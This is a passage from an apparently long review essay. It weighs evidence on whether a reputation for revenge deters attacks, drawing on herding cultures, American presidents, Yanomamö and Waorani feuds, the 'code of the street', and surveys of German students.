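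The timing of the clashes is more informative. The descendants of herders saw considerably more violence than others after a year with conflict, but were no more likely to see it after a year without conflict. Over shorter periods, Cao and colleagues found that the effect was strongest in the ten days after a clash and had nearly disappeared after 40 days. Anthropologists have described herders who strike back quickly so that the enemy will know which offense they are answering. This makes sense for a deterrent, because punishment cannot discourage an offense if the attacker does not connect the two.

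Cao and colleagues also searched written descriptions of about 130,000 violent events in Africa for mentions of revenge. In one case, soldiers in Akot killed a young man from a group of herders for looting. His group killed six policemen and four soldiers in retaliation, and two civilians also died. Only 1,973 descriptions mentioned revenge, which is certainly an undercount of revenge attacks because many descriptions are very brief. But a tradition of herding strongly predicted whether a group's territory had seen conflicts whose descriptions mentioned revenge, and barely predicted other conflicts.

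In surveys of about 74,000 people in 75 countries, people from regions with more herding ancestry were more willing to punish unfair treatment, even when doing so would hurt them. Herding peoples' traditional stories also contain more revenge and punishment than other peoples' stories do.

These are correlations, so something other than honor could explain them. For example, some herders move with the seasons and come into conflict with farmers whose crops their animals trample. But Cao and colleagues also found the effect among settled herders and outside the growing season. Any other hidden cause would have to produce conflicts only after earlier conflicts, and mainly ones that involve revenge. Such a cause is possible, but most of the obvious alternatives don't fit that pattern.

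One result fits the original theory less well. The absence of law is half of Nisbett and Cohen's explanation, but *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (2022), an earlier draft by the same team, found that herding did not matter more among peoples who had historically lived without a state. Perhaps historical states seldom protected people's cattle.

Cao and colleagues examine whether herders' revenge norms deter attacks. In theory, a people known for revenge should not have more conflict than others, because potential attackers will leave them alone. They argue that their results are consistent with this, since herders' descendants have no more conflict than others until a first clash occurs. First clashes still happen because people misread threats, or because someone gains from starting a fight that harms the rest of the group.

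The results are also consistent with no deterrence at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a herding people and a farming people each suffer ten first attacks in a decade, and that the herders retaliate for eight and the farmers for three. If herds are so tempting that the herders would otherwise have suffered 20 attacks, their reputation has prevented ten. If they would have suffered ten anyway, it has prevented none, and their five extra retaliations have gained them nothing. The conflict data would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to estimate how often herders without a revenge norm are attacked, and such herders are hard to find.

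The harm from revenge is easier to see than its deterrent effect. Groups with a herding tradition have more deaths in conflict, and this link is stronger for long conflicts than for short ones. Whether or not revenge deters a first attack, it appears to make escalation more likely after one.

### When victims take revenge and when they spread the word

Revenge is only one way to deter cheating. A victim can instead warn others, so that the cheat loses future business. Otto (2026), in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, asks why some societies rely on revenge and others on gossip. Pashtun tribes, for example, follow a moral code that requires violent revenge, while Chinese clans historically excluded offenders from future dealings.

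In Otto's model, one stranger decides whether to trust another. The trusted partner can take an agreed share of the gains or cheat by taking everything, which leaves the victim with a loss. The victim can then hurt the cheat by accepting a further loss, but both move on to new partners afterwards. The victim therefore gains nothing from teaching the cheat a lesson, and any benefit has to come from what future partners conclude.

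In an honor culture, people believe that a decent person always retaliates. When they meet someone who once let an offense pass, they conclude that this person will never retaliate, and they cheat. To avoid being cheated later, a victim has to take revenge now, even at a loss. Otto contrasts honor with dignity, the belief that a person's moral standing depends only on their own conduct. Where people think that way, future partners infer nothing when a victim lets an offense pass, so victims gain nothing from revenge and don't take it. Both beliefs sustain themselves, so two societies in the same material circumstances could differ in whether revenge is worthwhile, simply because people expect different things of one another.

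The model also implies that a victim living under such a code has to retaliate even if they privately think the offender is not a bad person and would behave well in future, because their neighbors are judging them and not the offender. McCullough and colleagues think the human capacity for forgiveness evolved to protect valuable relationships. It would incline the victim to let the matter go, but under an honor code that would damage their standing with the neighbors.

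Otto predicts that revenge should be more common among patient people, because it harms the avenger now and brings benefits only later. It should be less common where people rely heavily on returning favors. People there have to leave their partners a larger share of the gains, so each new partnership is worth less to them and a reputation for retaliating protects something less valuable. Gossip should be less common among patient people and more common where people rely heavily on returning favors.

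To test this, Otto went through 2,552 passages that anthropologists had written about traditional societies, and counted a society as relying on revenge if people there considered it a proper response to many kinds of offense, even at some loss or risk to the avenger. Otto then used traditional stories to measure the values of the 128 societies in the final sample. A society that scored one standard deviation higher on honor was 18 to 20 percentage points more likely to rely on revenge. Patience raised the likelihood by about as much, and an emphasis on returning favors lowered it by about as much. In survey data from 184 regions in 31 present-day countries, people's willingness to punish at their own expense also rose with honor and patience and fell with an emphasis on returning favors.

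The result for honor supports the model less well than the results for patience and for returning favors. Otto measured honor by how often a society's stories mention revenge, aggression and anger, compared with forgiveness and mercy. We would expect people who tell many stories about revenge to take revenge too, a circularity that the other two results avoid.

Societies that relied on revenge were also somewhat more likely to use gossip, though in many of the tests this could have been due to chance. The combination would make sense, because revenge deters people who did not see it only if somebody tells them. Otto's data record which method people used but not how much cheating went on, so they cannot show whether the Pashtun code prevented more dishonesty than the Chinese clans did, or how much harm either caused.

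### Presidents from the South

International politics, like the frontier, has no police force to call, and leaders have often reasoned like Nisbett and Cohen's herders. In 431 BCE, Pericles persuaded the Athenians to refuse a minor Spartan demand by arguing that if they gave way, a greater demand would follow. The Peloponnesian War began soon after. Dafoe (2012), in *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, cites a count by the political scientist Ned Lebow in which standing or revenge was the main motive in 73 of 94 wars.

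Dafoe studies leaders' concern for their reputation for resolve. Resolve means the probability that a leader would escalate a given dispute to war, and a reputation for resolve is what others infer about that probability from the leader's past behavior. The effects of this concern are hard to measure because it influences which disputes occur. Opponents who know that a leader will fight may avoid a dispute unless the stakes are high, so the disputes that remain will be unusually serious. Counting a tough leader's disputes would therefore reveal little about the effects of concern for reputation.

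Dafoe and Devin Caughey looked for leaders whose concern for reputation differed for reasons unrelated to the disputes they faced. About a third of American presidents grew up in the South, in a culture that taught them to defend their honor. Dafoe and Caughey compared disputes under these presidents with disputes under the others, and many of their comparisons matched presidents who faced similar circumstances. They checked the results by calculating how often a difference as large would appear if the label "Southern" were assigned to presidents at random.

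In the published version, *Honor and War* (2016), Dafoe and Caughey report that disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve force as those under other presidents, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in victory for the United States. The pattern held in most of the matched comparisons, but the number of presidents is small, and a president's origins are correlated with party and era.

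The southern presidents' victories are the closest thing to evidence in this section that readiness to fight is beneficial. If these presidents had merely been more belligerent, they might have fought more without winning more often. But winning a dispute is different from preventing one, and an opponent who gives in may be yielding to extortion rather than abandoning an attack. The study also does not measure the value of the victories, so it cannot show whether they justified the additional force and longer disputes.

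Dafoe also compared the same leaders at different points in their time in office. A new leader has little reputation yet and many years to benefit from one, much like the chain store in its first few towns. Leaders should therefore care most about looking resolute early on, and their behavior in conflicts changed over their tenure as this predicts. Dafoe concludes that concern for reputation is an extremely important cause of war.

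That conclusion is about what leaders care about, and some scholars think their opponents take no notice of it. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it kept its word before. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. On Press's reading of the records, American and British officials kept taking Soviet threats seriously because Soviet power was growing.

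Dafoe replies that Press's choice of cases affects the result, and that it is hard to show that leaders drew no conclusions from past behavior, because officials may not write down what everyone in the room already believes. Also, if no one doubts a country's resolve, a challenger may never start a crisis, so the crises historians can study are disproportionately ones in which reputation failed to deter the challenger.

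Reputation may also matter less between states than between herders. A cattle thief has known his next target for years, and how that man responded to the last theft is a good guide to how he will respond to the next. States change leaders, and a government that would fight over its own border may not fight over a distant ally's. If Press is right even for some of these cases, a leader who goes to war to look resolute suffers the losses of war without raising the next opponent's estimate of *p*.

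## Blood revenge among the Yanomamö and the Waorani

In two societies of the Amazon rainforest, anthropologists have recorded what happened to individual people who retaliated, which counts of homicides and wars rarely show. Men in both societies regularly killed to avenge dead relatives, and they had no police or courts to turn to. The Yanomamö, about 15,000 people in southern Venezuela and northern Brazil, lived in some 200 independent villages. The Waorani of eastern Ecuador numbered 500 to 700 in 1958, when they first made peaceful contact with outsiders. If revenge evolved as a deterrent, we would expect the men most willing to take revenge in such societies to have left more descendants than other men.

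### Who raided and who died

Napoleon Chagnon's *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988) draws on 23 years of visits to the Yanomamö. Most of their fights began over women, and the fighters seldom meant to kill. But once someone died, the victim's relatives organized a raid. Ten to 20 men walked for up to four or five days, ambushed the enemy village at dawn, shot one or two people with arrows and ran. Before leaving, they made an effigy of the person they most wanted to kill, but they usually shot the first man they met.

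Yanomamö men did not have to join raids, and some never did. Others turned back on the way, complaining of illness or a thorn in the foot, and a few privately admitted to Chagnon that they were afraid. A man who repeatedly turned back became known as a coward, and other men began to pursue his wife. But a man with close relatives in the enemy village could stay home without disgrace.

Under what anthropologists call collective liability, all members of a group are held responsible for what one of them does. Broadstreet's *Revenge*, a blog post on the social science of vengeance, explains that any relative of the victim may take revenge and any relative of the offender may suffer it. This could strengthen deterrence, because a hot-headed man's relatives have reason to restrain him. It also means that much of the retaliation falls on people who did not commit the offense, which gives the families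 of those killed a grievance of their own.

The Yanomamö also avenged deaths that no enemy had caused. They blamed sorcery for most fatal illnesses and accidents, and always blamed enemy shamans when an infant died. A long war could begin when a bereaved family killed a visitor from the village it suspected. These deaths resemble the false alarms in the model of Baliga and colleagues. No reputation for revenge could have prevented them, because the threat of revenge does not deter disease or snakes.

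Waorani raids were similar but less selective. In *Rage, Revenge, and Religion*, Boster, Yost and Peeke report that men who had calmed down since the offense worked themselves back into a fury while they made their spears. They attacked a longhouse at night and fled. Here too a man could decline, but nearly all who lived past early adulthood took part in a killing. The University of Utah's *War and marriage* describes a study of 49 raids by 81 men, in which an organizer had to persuade others to follow him. Men tended to raid with relatives whose families could provide spouses for them or their children, and in-laws pressured some of them.

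Geketa, the leader of one of the main Waorani groups, told Boster and colleagues about his feud. After a snake killed the son of a man named Imä, Imä accused Geketa's father of sorcery and speared him along with several other men and women. Another death from snakebite then set off a raid against the men who had speared them. After more killings on both sides, Geketa told his companions to wait until their enemies thought everyone in his group was dead. His group then killed ten people, including two toddlers. Their enemies had earlier speared two of the group's own toddlers.

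*Reciprocities and Realities* (Robarchek and Robarchek, 1998) attributes more than 40% of Waorani deaths over several generations to raids by other Waorani, and nearly 20% to fighting with outsiders.

### Whether a fierce reputation kept attackers away

The Yanomamö told Chagnon that groups known for swift retaliation suffered fewer attacks. In one example he gives, raiders killed the headman of a village of about 75 people in January 1965, and the villagers were so demoralized that they took no revenge for about a year. They sought refuge with neighboring groups, whose men seduced the villagers' women and took several by force, correctly predicting that the villagers would do nothing. The villagers regained their independence after they started raiding again.

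This is one of the few cases where an observer could see what happened when people stopped retaliating. It fits the theory well, since the neighbors acted on a prediction of how the group would respond. But the group had also lost its leader and depended on its hosts for protection, so it would have been an easy target even if it had been known for revenge.

Chagnon's figures for individuals give less support to deterrence. Killers lost about as many close relatives to violence as other men did, though they should have lost fewer if they deterred attacks on their families. He points out that villages often split, which leaves a killer with relatives in distant places where his reputation cannot protect them. Within his own village, any protection would also cover the families of men who never raided. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that comparing whole villages would be a better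 test. One village was home to eight of the 11 men who had each taken part in ten or more killings, and it would be useful to know whether its people died violently less often than people in neighboring villages.

In the dozen Yanomamö villages Chagnon studied most closely, 44% of men aged 25 or older had taken part in a killing, and violence caused about 30% of deaths among adult men. Nearly 70% of people aged 40 or older had lost a parent, sibling or child to violence. At these rates, the threat of revenge either often failed to deter killings or prevented even more of them.

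Feuding societies can be much calmer than this. The sociologist Roger Gould, whose work Broadstreet describes, found in court records that acts of revenge were rare in Corsica, despite the island's reputation for honor culture. Revenge may have been rare because the threat of it deterred offenses, or because most people talked about revenge more than they wanted it.

### Wives and children

A Yanomamö man who had killed went through a purification ceremony, which Chagnon used to identify killers. He found 137 living men who had performed it, and 60% of them had taken part in only one killing. The 137 men had an average of 1.63 wives and 4.91 children, while the other 243 men averaged 0.63 wives and 1.59 children.

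| Age | Wives, killers | Wives, other men | Children, killers | Children, other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 1.14 | 0.97 | 2.83 | 2.02 |
| Over 40 | 2.09 | 1.17 | 6.99 | 4.19 |

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that killers tend to be older than other men and are more likely to be headmen, and that older men and headmen have more children anyway. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare* reviews the dispute. Ferguson is partly right about age. More than half of the killers were over 40, compared with fewer than a fifth of the other men. If the other men had the same mix of ages as the killers, they would average about 3.0 children, and the killers' advantage would shrink from three times as many children to about 60% more. Age may also explain some of the remaining gap, because the oldest age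 group has no upper limit.

The objection about headmen is harder to settle. Twelve of the 13 headmen in the sample were killers, and the other had only recently become headman. Traditions of Conflict argues that if a man practically has to kill to lead a village, excluding headmen hides one way that killing leads to more children. But headmen have more relatives than other men and decide whether to avenge a death, so some of them may have killed because they were already leaders. Chagnon checked whether killers came disproportionately from the largest descent groups and found that they did not. In his reply to Ferguson, he allowed that too much violence might not help a man have many children, but maintained that men who killed in moderation had more children than men who never killed.

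Ferguson also pointed out that the sample left out dead men. If avengers often died young, the survivors would make revenge look safer than it was. Chagnon looked at 15 recent killings and thought few of the victims had been killers, because most of the men among them were young. But he did not have their histories, and some may have died on their first raid. Critics such as the anthropologist Bruce Albert also disputed whether the ceremony was a good measure of killing. According to the blog Singing to the Plants (2009), a man might go through it after shooting an arrow into a corpse or attacking an enemy by magic.

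Even if killers did have more children, deterrence may not be the reason. Chagnon attributes their advantage mainly to having more wives, some taken by force and others married because families saw killers as desirable husbands. Taking women by force is a gain from attacking people, not from deterring them. Chagnon acknowledges that he cannot tell how much of the advantage came from avenging relatives.

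In *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador*, Beckerman and colleagues (2009) tried to avoid these problems. They interviewed 121 elders and compiled complete raiding histories for 95 warriors, living and dead. They ranked the men by the number of raids they had joined and accounted for age. The more aggressive men had no more wives or children than milder men, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age, according to Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl*.

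This study has weaknesses too. According to *Waorani Warfare*, a seminar report from SAR, the researchers later found in their data that two of the 95 men had killed far more people than anyone else, so those two may have influenced the overall result. The number of raids a man joined is also a crude measure of his ferocity. The analysis left out raids on outsiders, which may have made up 20% to 25% of the total and were especially dangerous because outsiders usually had guns.

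According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, two men took part in or provoked the great majority of Waorani raids until their enemies killed them in revenge. These are presumably the two extreme cases, and if so, having the most fearsome reputations in the society did not save them.

Because nearly all Waorani men took part in killings, the study compares men who retaliated often with men who retaliated less. It cannot show how a man who never retaliated would have fared among neighbors who did. A moderate reputation for retaliation might have protected a man, and further raids might have made him more enemies than they deterred.

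Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Among the Ache of Paraguay, killers' children were more likely to survive. Glowacki and Wrangham, in *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, studied 120 men among the Nyangatom, herders on the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan. Of the 29 elders, those whom their peers remembered as prolific raiders had more wives and children than the rest. Younger raiders and men who led large battles had no such advantage.

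Glowacki and Wrangham explain the difference by what happens to stolen cattle. A Nyangatom man needs at least 30 cattle to marry, but a young raider usually has to give what he captures to his father's relatives. He can then claim animals from them later, when he wants another wife, if he lives long enough. These men raided to steal livestock, not to avenge anyone, so their success is evidence that theft can be profitable but provides little evidence about deterrence. The raids may even indicate that the victims had failed to deter the thieves.

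### Pauses between raids

Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the timing of revenge may explain why Yanomamö killers did well and Waorani killers did badly. Yanomamö wars had peaceful intervals, in which a successful warrior could marry and raise children. The Waorani wanted to eliminate the other side and had no custom of stopping once losses were about equal. They sometimes started new violence over events from their grandparents' generation, so a warrior's family was never safe for long.

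The mechanism is plausible, and it fits Myerson's point that a threat deters only if people can avoid the punishment by behaving well. A Waorani group that expected its enemies to attack sooner or later had little reason not to raid them. Boster and colleagues rank fear of an attack second only to revenge as a motive for raiding. Penn State reports that the Yanomamö population had grown for two centuries despite chronic warfare, while the Waorani were on their way to killing themselves off.

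Still, two societies are little evidence for an explanation. They also differed in population, settlement size and length of contact with outsiders, any of which might account for the result. Ferguson thinks that competition for machetes and other Western goods increased violence among the Yanomamö. The researchers also measured aggression differently, by a ceremony among the Yanomamö and by a count of raids among the Waorani, and only the Waorani study included the dead. These differences in method may explain part of the contrast.

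The difference in timing is not clear-cut either. The Yanomamö village that lost its headman in 1965 was still raiding the group responsible ten years later, when that group lived nearly four days' walk away. The oldest Waorani remembered periods of peace in their youth, before four decades of almost continuous raiding. Comparing those periods with the later decades would be a better test of whether pauses matter. If they do, aggressive Waorani men should have raised more surviving children in the calmer years. At the time of the seminar, the researchers planned to separate their data by period and place.

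### How the killing stopped

The Waorani knew that they were destroying themselves, and they tried to make peace by exchanging gifts and spouses, but the truces kept breaking down. Geketa said that they would agree to stop, and then someone would kill again. Some groups fled and others tried to exterminate their enemies, but neither ended the killing.

Peaceful contact began through a small group of American Protestant missionaries, accompanied by Dayuma, a Waorani woman who was Geketa's niece. The Waorani had earlier speared five male missionaries to death. The group included one victim's sister and another's widow, who came to live among the Waorani and did not take revenge. Geketa and others who had taken part in the spearing converted early. Between 1967 and 1973, more than 500 Waorani moved to the converts' settlement, where former enemies fed and nursed those who arrived hungry and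 sick.

Boster and colleagues see conversion as a believable promise not to retaliate. Anger had made threats credible, but nothing had made offers of peace credible. Geketa had many enemies, yet he gave up some of his protection by telling his relatives not to avenge him if anyone killed him. When young men killed his sister years later, he did not retaliate, and said afterwards, "Had I not believed, they would all be dead now." Given his record of fighting, nobody could mistake this for weakness. Someone who had never fought might have found it much harder to renounce revenge safely.

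The converts also gained medicine, trade goods, spouses and a refuge, so it is hard to know how much the promise contributed. Boster and colleagues recognize these motives but think the earliest converts mainly wanted to end the feud. Boster's co-author Catherine Peeke had helped translate the New Testament into the Waorani language, and a reviewer raised the possibility of bias. They reply that she joined after the others had first presented the analysis. Robarchek and Robarchek, who were not part of that team, agree that the missionaries persuaded the Waorani rather than conquering them. There were never more than half a dozen missionaries, and the Ecuadorian state had little power in the region. Occasional raids continued, including two in the 1990s on suspected sorcerers outside the tribe, in which the attackers killed whole families.

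Other feuding peoples had a customary way to end a feud. The best-known example is the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in *The Nuer* (1940). A killer took refuge at once in the home of a mediator called a leopard-skin chief, where the victim's relatives would not attack him. After some weeks the chief asked the killer's family to pay compensation, traditionally 40 to 50 cattle, and urged the victim's family to accept. Honor required them to refuse at first. The chief might then threaten to curse them, and they could give way to him without appearing weak to their neighbors.

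The chief could not force anyone to pay or accept compensation, and resentment often outlasted the payment. Settlement was most likely between people who lived close together and had to keep dealing with each other, and Nuer of different tribes did not expect compensation. The threat of revenge therefore remained, and it made the killer's family willing to part with its cattle. The custom gave both families a way to stop the killing after one death, which the Waorani lacked.

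Families can also use such payments of property to settle a death that a relative caused by accident. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that in many societies a victim's family may demand compensation or take revenge without asking whether the killer meant any harm.

Courts and police are a more complete remedy, but people who rely on revenge may be slow to accept them. Broadstreet describes a model in which outside enforcement at first undermines an honor culture by punishing the avengers whose threats had kept order, and cheating may increase for a time. Some people living with feuds still wanted police and laws. In 1987 a young Yanomamö man who had trained as a nurse in the territorial capital told Chagnon that he had asked the governor to send them to his people, so that they could stop fighting wars of revenge and living in constant fear.

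## Whether a violent reputation protects young people in dangerous neighborhoods

Unlike the Yanomamö, people in poor neighborhoods in American cities have police to call, but many don't trust them to help, and some rely on a reputation for retaliating instead. The sociologist Elijah Anderson described this way of life in a magazine essay, *The code of the streets* (1994), and a book, *Code of the Street* (1999). The insult experiments on southern students measured how people respond to an affront, whereas Anderson also claims that young people who seem ready to retaliate suffer fewer attacks.

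### The street code as a shield

The code is a set of unwritten rules about when to use violence, and it centers on respect. Anderson wrote that people who look like pushovers "most often get picked on" and become victims of robbery and pointless violence. Showing a readiness to retaliate is "a kind of shield" against this. In The Penn Gazette's *Setting the Record Straight*, Anderson traces the code to a feeling that the police and other city agencies have abandoned the neighborhood, so people have to defend themselves.

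Most families in these neighborhoods do not raise their children to live by the code, but the children learn its rules anyway. Many of them act tough where it seems necessary and behave conventionally elsewhere, which Anderson called code-switching. He also thought the code made neighborhoods more dangerous, because when some people carry weapons for protection, others feel they must do the same. If he was right, each person is safer following the code than ignoring it, although everyone would be safer if nobody followed it.

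### A test on 720 adolescents

Stewart, Schreck and Simons (2006), in *I Ain't Gonna Let No One Disrespect Me*, tested whether the code protects individuals by interviewing 720 African American adolescents from 259 neighborhoods in Georgia and Iowa. The adolescents were 10 to 13 years old at the first interview, in 1997, and 12 to 15 at the second, in 1999. They rated seven statements, such as that it is important to get even with someone who uses violence against you, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), for a total score between 7 and 28. They also reported how often in the past year someone in their neighborhood had attacked them badly enough to leave bruises, cuts or broken bones. At the second interview, 19% reported at least one such attack.

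Adolescents who endorsed the code more strongly in 1997 suffered more attacks by 1999, whereas they should have suffered fewer if the code protected them. A one-unit increase in support for the code was associated with 16% more attacks, after Stewart and colleagues accounted for earlier attacks, the adolescent's own violence, violent friends, parental supervision and neighborhood conditions. Their table gives standardized figures, so a unit is probably one standard deviation, or about 3.6 points on the scale. The adolescents suffered an average of 0.19 attacks a year, so 16% more would mean about three extra attacks a year for every 100 adolescents.

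The same increase in support for the code was associated with about 42% more attacks in the most violent quarter of neighborhoods, compared with 11% in the least violent quarter. This is contrary to Anderson's account, which also implies that a violent reputation should protect young people most in the most dangerous places. Among adolescents who cared little for the code, those in violent neighborhoods suffered barely more attacks than those in calm ones.

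Some figures in the paper are inconsistent. It reports an average score of 20.2 for adolescents who had suffered an attack and 13.7 for the others, which implies about 14.9 for the whole group, but the main table gives 16.5. This may be an error in one table, but it makes support from other studies more important.

Two later papers do link belief in the code to more victimization, at least for some people. McNeeley and Wilcox (2015), in *Street Codes, Routine Activities, Neighbourhood Context and Victimization*, found that belief in the code raised the risk only for people who led more public lives. According to *The code of the street and violent versus property crime victimization* (2015), believers suffered more assaults, break-ins and vandalism, probably because they behaved in ways that provoked others to retaliate. Theft was unrelated to belief in the code, so these results don't show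 the protection from thieves that Nisbett and Cohen's herders supposedly sought by fighting over insults.

### Why a tough reputation might attract attacks

A young man who wants respect gains more from beating someone everyone fears than from beating a weakling, whereas a thief gains the same amount from a herd whoever owns it. Anderson described people "campaigning for respect" in this way, and Stewart and colleagues suggest that such people seek out the toughest person in the neighborhood. In the attacker's condition, a fearsome reputation would then raise the gain *g* as well as the expected loss *p* × *L*, so it could bring more attacks even if every attacker believed the threat.

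Under the code, people can also earn respect by being rude and confrontational, but those they insult are expected to retaliate, often with greater force. Picking fights undermines deterrence too, because other people then can't avoid trouble by behaving well. Code-switchers may also bluff so badly that attackers see through them. Stewart and colleagues could not test any of these explanations.

Berg, Stewart and colleagues (2012), in *The Victim–Offender Overlap in Context*, found some support for the idea that provocation is to blame. They used the same survey, so their results are not independent confirmation, but they also asked parents and other caregivers how far people in their neighborhood accepted the code. Where acceptance was high, adolescents who had committed violence had 2.7 times the odds of later being attacked or threatened, and victims had three times the odds of later committing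 violence. Where acceptance was low, having been violent made no reliable difference to the odds of being attacked or threatened.

This pattern looks like retaliation and counter-retaliation, although the data do not record who attacked whom. Living in such a neighborhood also raised the risk for adolescents who had not been violent, so the code may harm even people who do not follow it.

### Evidence that toughness protects

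Stewart and colleagues also describe research that supports Anderson. In a 2001 study by Stephen Baron, Leslie Kennedy and David Forde, homeless and runaway youths who were tougher, more aggressive and readier to retaliate had been victimized less. The sample was small, and the researchers measured toughness and victimization at a single point in time.

The other support comes from criminals. Bruce Jacobs interviewed 33 active offenders in St. Louis for *Typology of Street Criminal Retaliation* (2004). They used the threat of retaliation to protect themselves and gain respect. Jacobs and Wright explain in *Street Justice* that such offenders can hardly turn to the police, because an informal code forbids it and most police officials care little about their safety. One man from that book, quoted by Berg and colleagues, expected others to "try to come at me, the same day, the next day" if he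 overlooked even a small affront.

Jacobs sorted acts of retaliation by whether they were immediate and whether the avenger confronted the wrongdoer face to face. The offenders in the study valued direct confrontation and disproportionate retaliation, which Jacobs calls "punitive excess." Confrontation makes sense as a deterrent because the victim of secret revenge may not know whom to fear next time.

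These interviews are good evidence about why offenders retaliate, but weaker evidence that retaliation works. They include no comparison with offenders who didn't retaliate. Like Chagnon's sample of Yanomamö killers, they also leave out anyone who had already died because of retaliation. A 1996 study of gangs in the same city by Scott Decker and Barrik Van Winkle, described by Stewart and colleagues, suggests that this omission could matter. 86% of gang members said they had joined for protection. Of the 101 members interviewed, 11 were dead before the study ended and 24 were dead two years after it.

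### How both results could be right

Adolescents who endorse the code may differ from others in ways that put them at risk anyway, such as enjoying danger. Stewart and colleagues accounted for many such differences but could not measure them all. By interviewing the same people repeatedly, researchers can remove the influence of anything about a person that stays constant. Berg and Loeber (2011), in *Examining the Neighborhood Context of the Violent Offending-Victimization Relationship*, did this and still found that offenders in disadvantaged neighborhoods suffered more violence. But Berg and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Ousey, Wilcox and Fisher in which the link between offending and victimization reversed once the researchers removed stable differences. Both studies examined offending rather than belief in the code, but their conflicting results make it less certain that the code itself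 causes the extra attacks.

Selection could also make toughness look more protective than it is. If young people who are bad at fighting leave the streets after a few beatings, the tough ones who remain will seem to owe their safety to their toughness.

Victims may also adopt the code after an attack, which would reverse cause and effect. Rich and Grey found in 2005 that young Black men who had been stabbed, shot or assaulted often adopted it to avoid looking like a "sucker." Stewart and colleagues checked for this and found that support for the code in 1997 predicted attacks in 1999, but attacks in 1997 did not predict later support for the code. The problem is more serious for the 2001 study of homeless youths, which had no earlier measurements. Youths who lose most of their fights may stop acting tough, and those who are seldom attacked may grow bolder.

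Age is another difference. The adolescents in the survey were at most 13 when they described their beliefs. The 125 homeless young men in a related study in a Canadian city, *Disputatiousness, Aggressiveness, and Victimization Among Street Youths* (Baron, Forde and Kennedy, 2007), were nearly 19 on average. A 12-year-old who believes in revenge can't usually do an attacker much harm, so *L* is small. A 12-year-old also usually has a home to go to and adults to ask for help. A reputation for retaliating may be more useful to an older person who can do serious damage and has no other protection. But the result from McNeeley and Wilcox counts against this explanation, because homeless youths spend most of their time in public, where belief in the code appeared to be most harmful.

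The most important difference may be what the researchers measured. Deterrence depends on what potential attackers believe, but Stewart and colleagues asked adolescents about their own beliefs. A boy could agree with all seven statements while everyone in his neighborhood considered him timid. The 2001 study measured tough behavior, which other people can see. The survey is therefore fairly strong evidence that believing in the code does not keep a child safe, but weaker evidence about whether a reputation for living by it does. A better test would be to ask classmates whom they would hesitate to attack, and then count the attacks on those people.

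### One student's readiness and a whole class's

Even if a violent reputation protects the person who has it, it may not reduce violence overall. Suppose a bully attacks ten classmates a year. If one student becomes known for hitting back, the bully can pick on someone else, and there are still ten attacks. If every student is ready to hit back, the bully has no safe target and may stop. But if the students feel obliged to answer every insult, they could also have many more fights with each other.

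Windzio and Baier (2023), in *Honor in the Wild*, tried to separate these effects with surveys of 26,284 students, about 15 years old, in 1,365 school classes in the German state of Lower Saxony. The students rated how much they agreed with statements, for example that a man is a weakling if he won't use violence to defend himself against insults. Each class's average rating measured how common such beliefs were among a student's classmates. The students also reported whether they had hit, kicked or extorted anyone at school in the previous semester, and 16% had. Because the study measured violence that students committed rather than violence they suffered, it cannot show whether a student's own readiness to retaliate kept that student safe.

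Windzio and Baier argue that widespread readiness to retaliate discourages people from challenging others to gain status. They draw on a 1973 model of animal conflict by John Maynard Smith and George Price. One type of animal in the model, the prober-retaliator, occasionally attacks, then continues if the opponent doesn't fight back and retreats if it does. Probing benefits an animal only when some others never fight back, so it should become rarer as retaliators become more common. In a class where most students would retaliate, a student who believes in honor should have less to gain by starting fights.

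Students who believed more strongly in honor were more violent, and so were students in classes where the belief was common. But a student's own belief mattered somewhat less in those classes. Strong believers were 7.9 percentage points more likely than weak believers to have been violent in classes where honor beliefs were weak overall, and 5.8 points more likely in classes where they were strong. When Windzio and Baier analyzed boys separately, the difference between these gaps could have been due to chance on their main measure of honor. They did not find more violence in classes where beliefs varied widely, though they had expected to because students testing others would find more easy targets there.

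Windzio and Baier's coefficients suggest that the gap narrows because weak believers fight more, rather than because strong believers fight less. Strong believers are about equally violent whether or not their classmates believe in honor, while weak believers are more violent when their classmates do. Deterrence might still be preventing strong believers from becoming even more violent in those classes. But the gap could also narrow without any deterrence if weak believers are defending themselves or copying their classmates.

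*Race, Code of the Street, and Violent Delinquency* (Stewart and Simons, 2010) reports the opposite pattern among African American adolescents, whose personal belief in the code raised violence more in neighborhoods where the code was widespread. Windzio and Baier write that they would expect this result if most violence were a response to other violence. Students in German schools can turn to teachers and working courts, which may keep fights from escalating as they do in neighborhoods where people distrust the police. Neither survey could vary how much people lost by fighting, as the laboratory experiments in the next section do.

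The narrowing, whatever its cause, is too small to make the German classes peaceful. Windzio and Baier calculate that if honor beliefs rose from the average to the level of the most honor-minded class in the survey, the share of violent students would rise from 16% to 27%. In their model, the share falls back to 16% only when honor beliefs are stronger than they would be in a class where every student fully agreed with every honor statement in the survey. They conclude that nobody should hope for deterrence to reduce violence in real schools.

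## Retaliation in laboratory games and simulations

An experimenter can control how much a fight costs and who starts it, whereas surveys of neighborhoods and school classes cannot vary the cost and seldom record who started the fight. However, experiments involve only small stakes and usually use students. Computer simulations have no real stakes, but they can follow a whole population until one way of behaving has replaced another.

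### Whether aggression makes others back down

In several laboratory experiments people backed down from aggressive opponents, but surveys like that of Stewart and colleagues find that aggressive people suffer more violence. Benard, Berg and Mize, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, suggest that the difference lies partly in whether the weaker side can arm itself, which most experiments don't allow. They cite a dispute in Corsica in the 1850s, in which a small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then with a knife, and lost both. He then borrowed a rifle and shot the larger man dead. They predicted that aggression would deter people when arming was expensive and provoke them when it was cheap.

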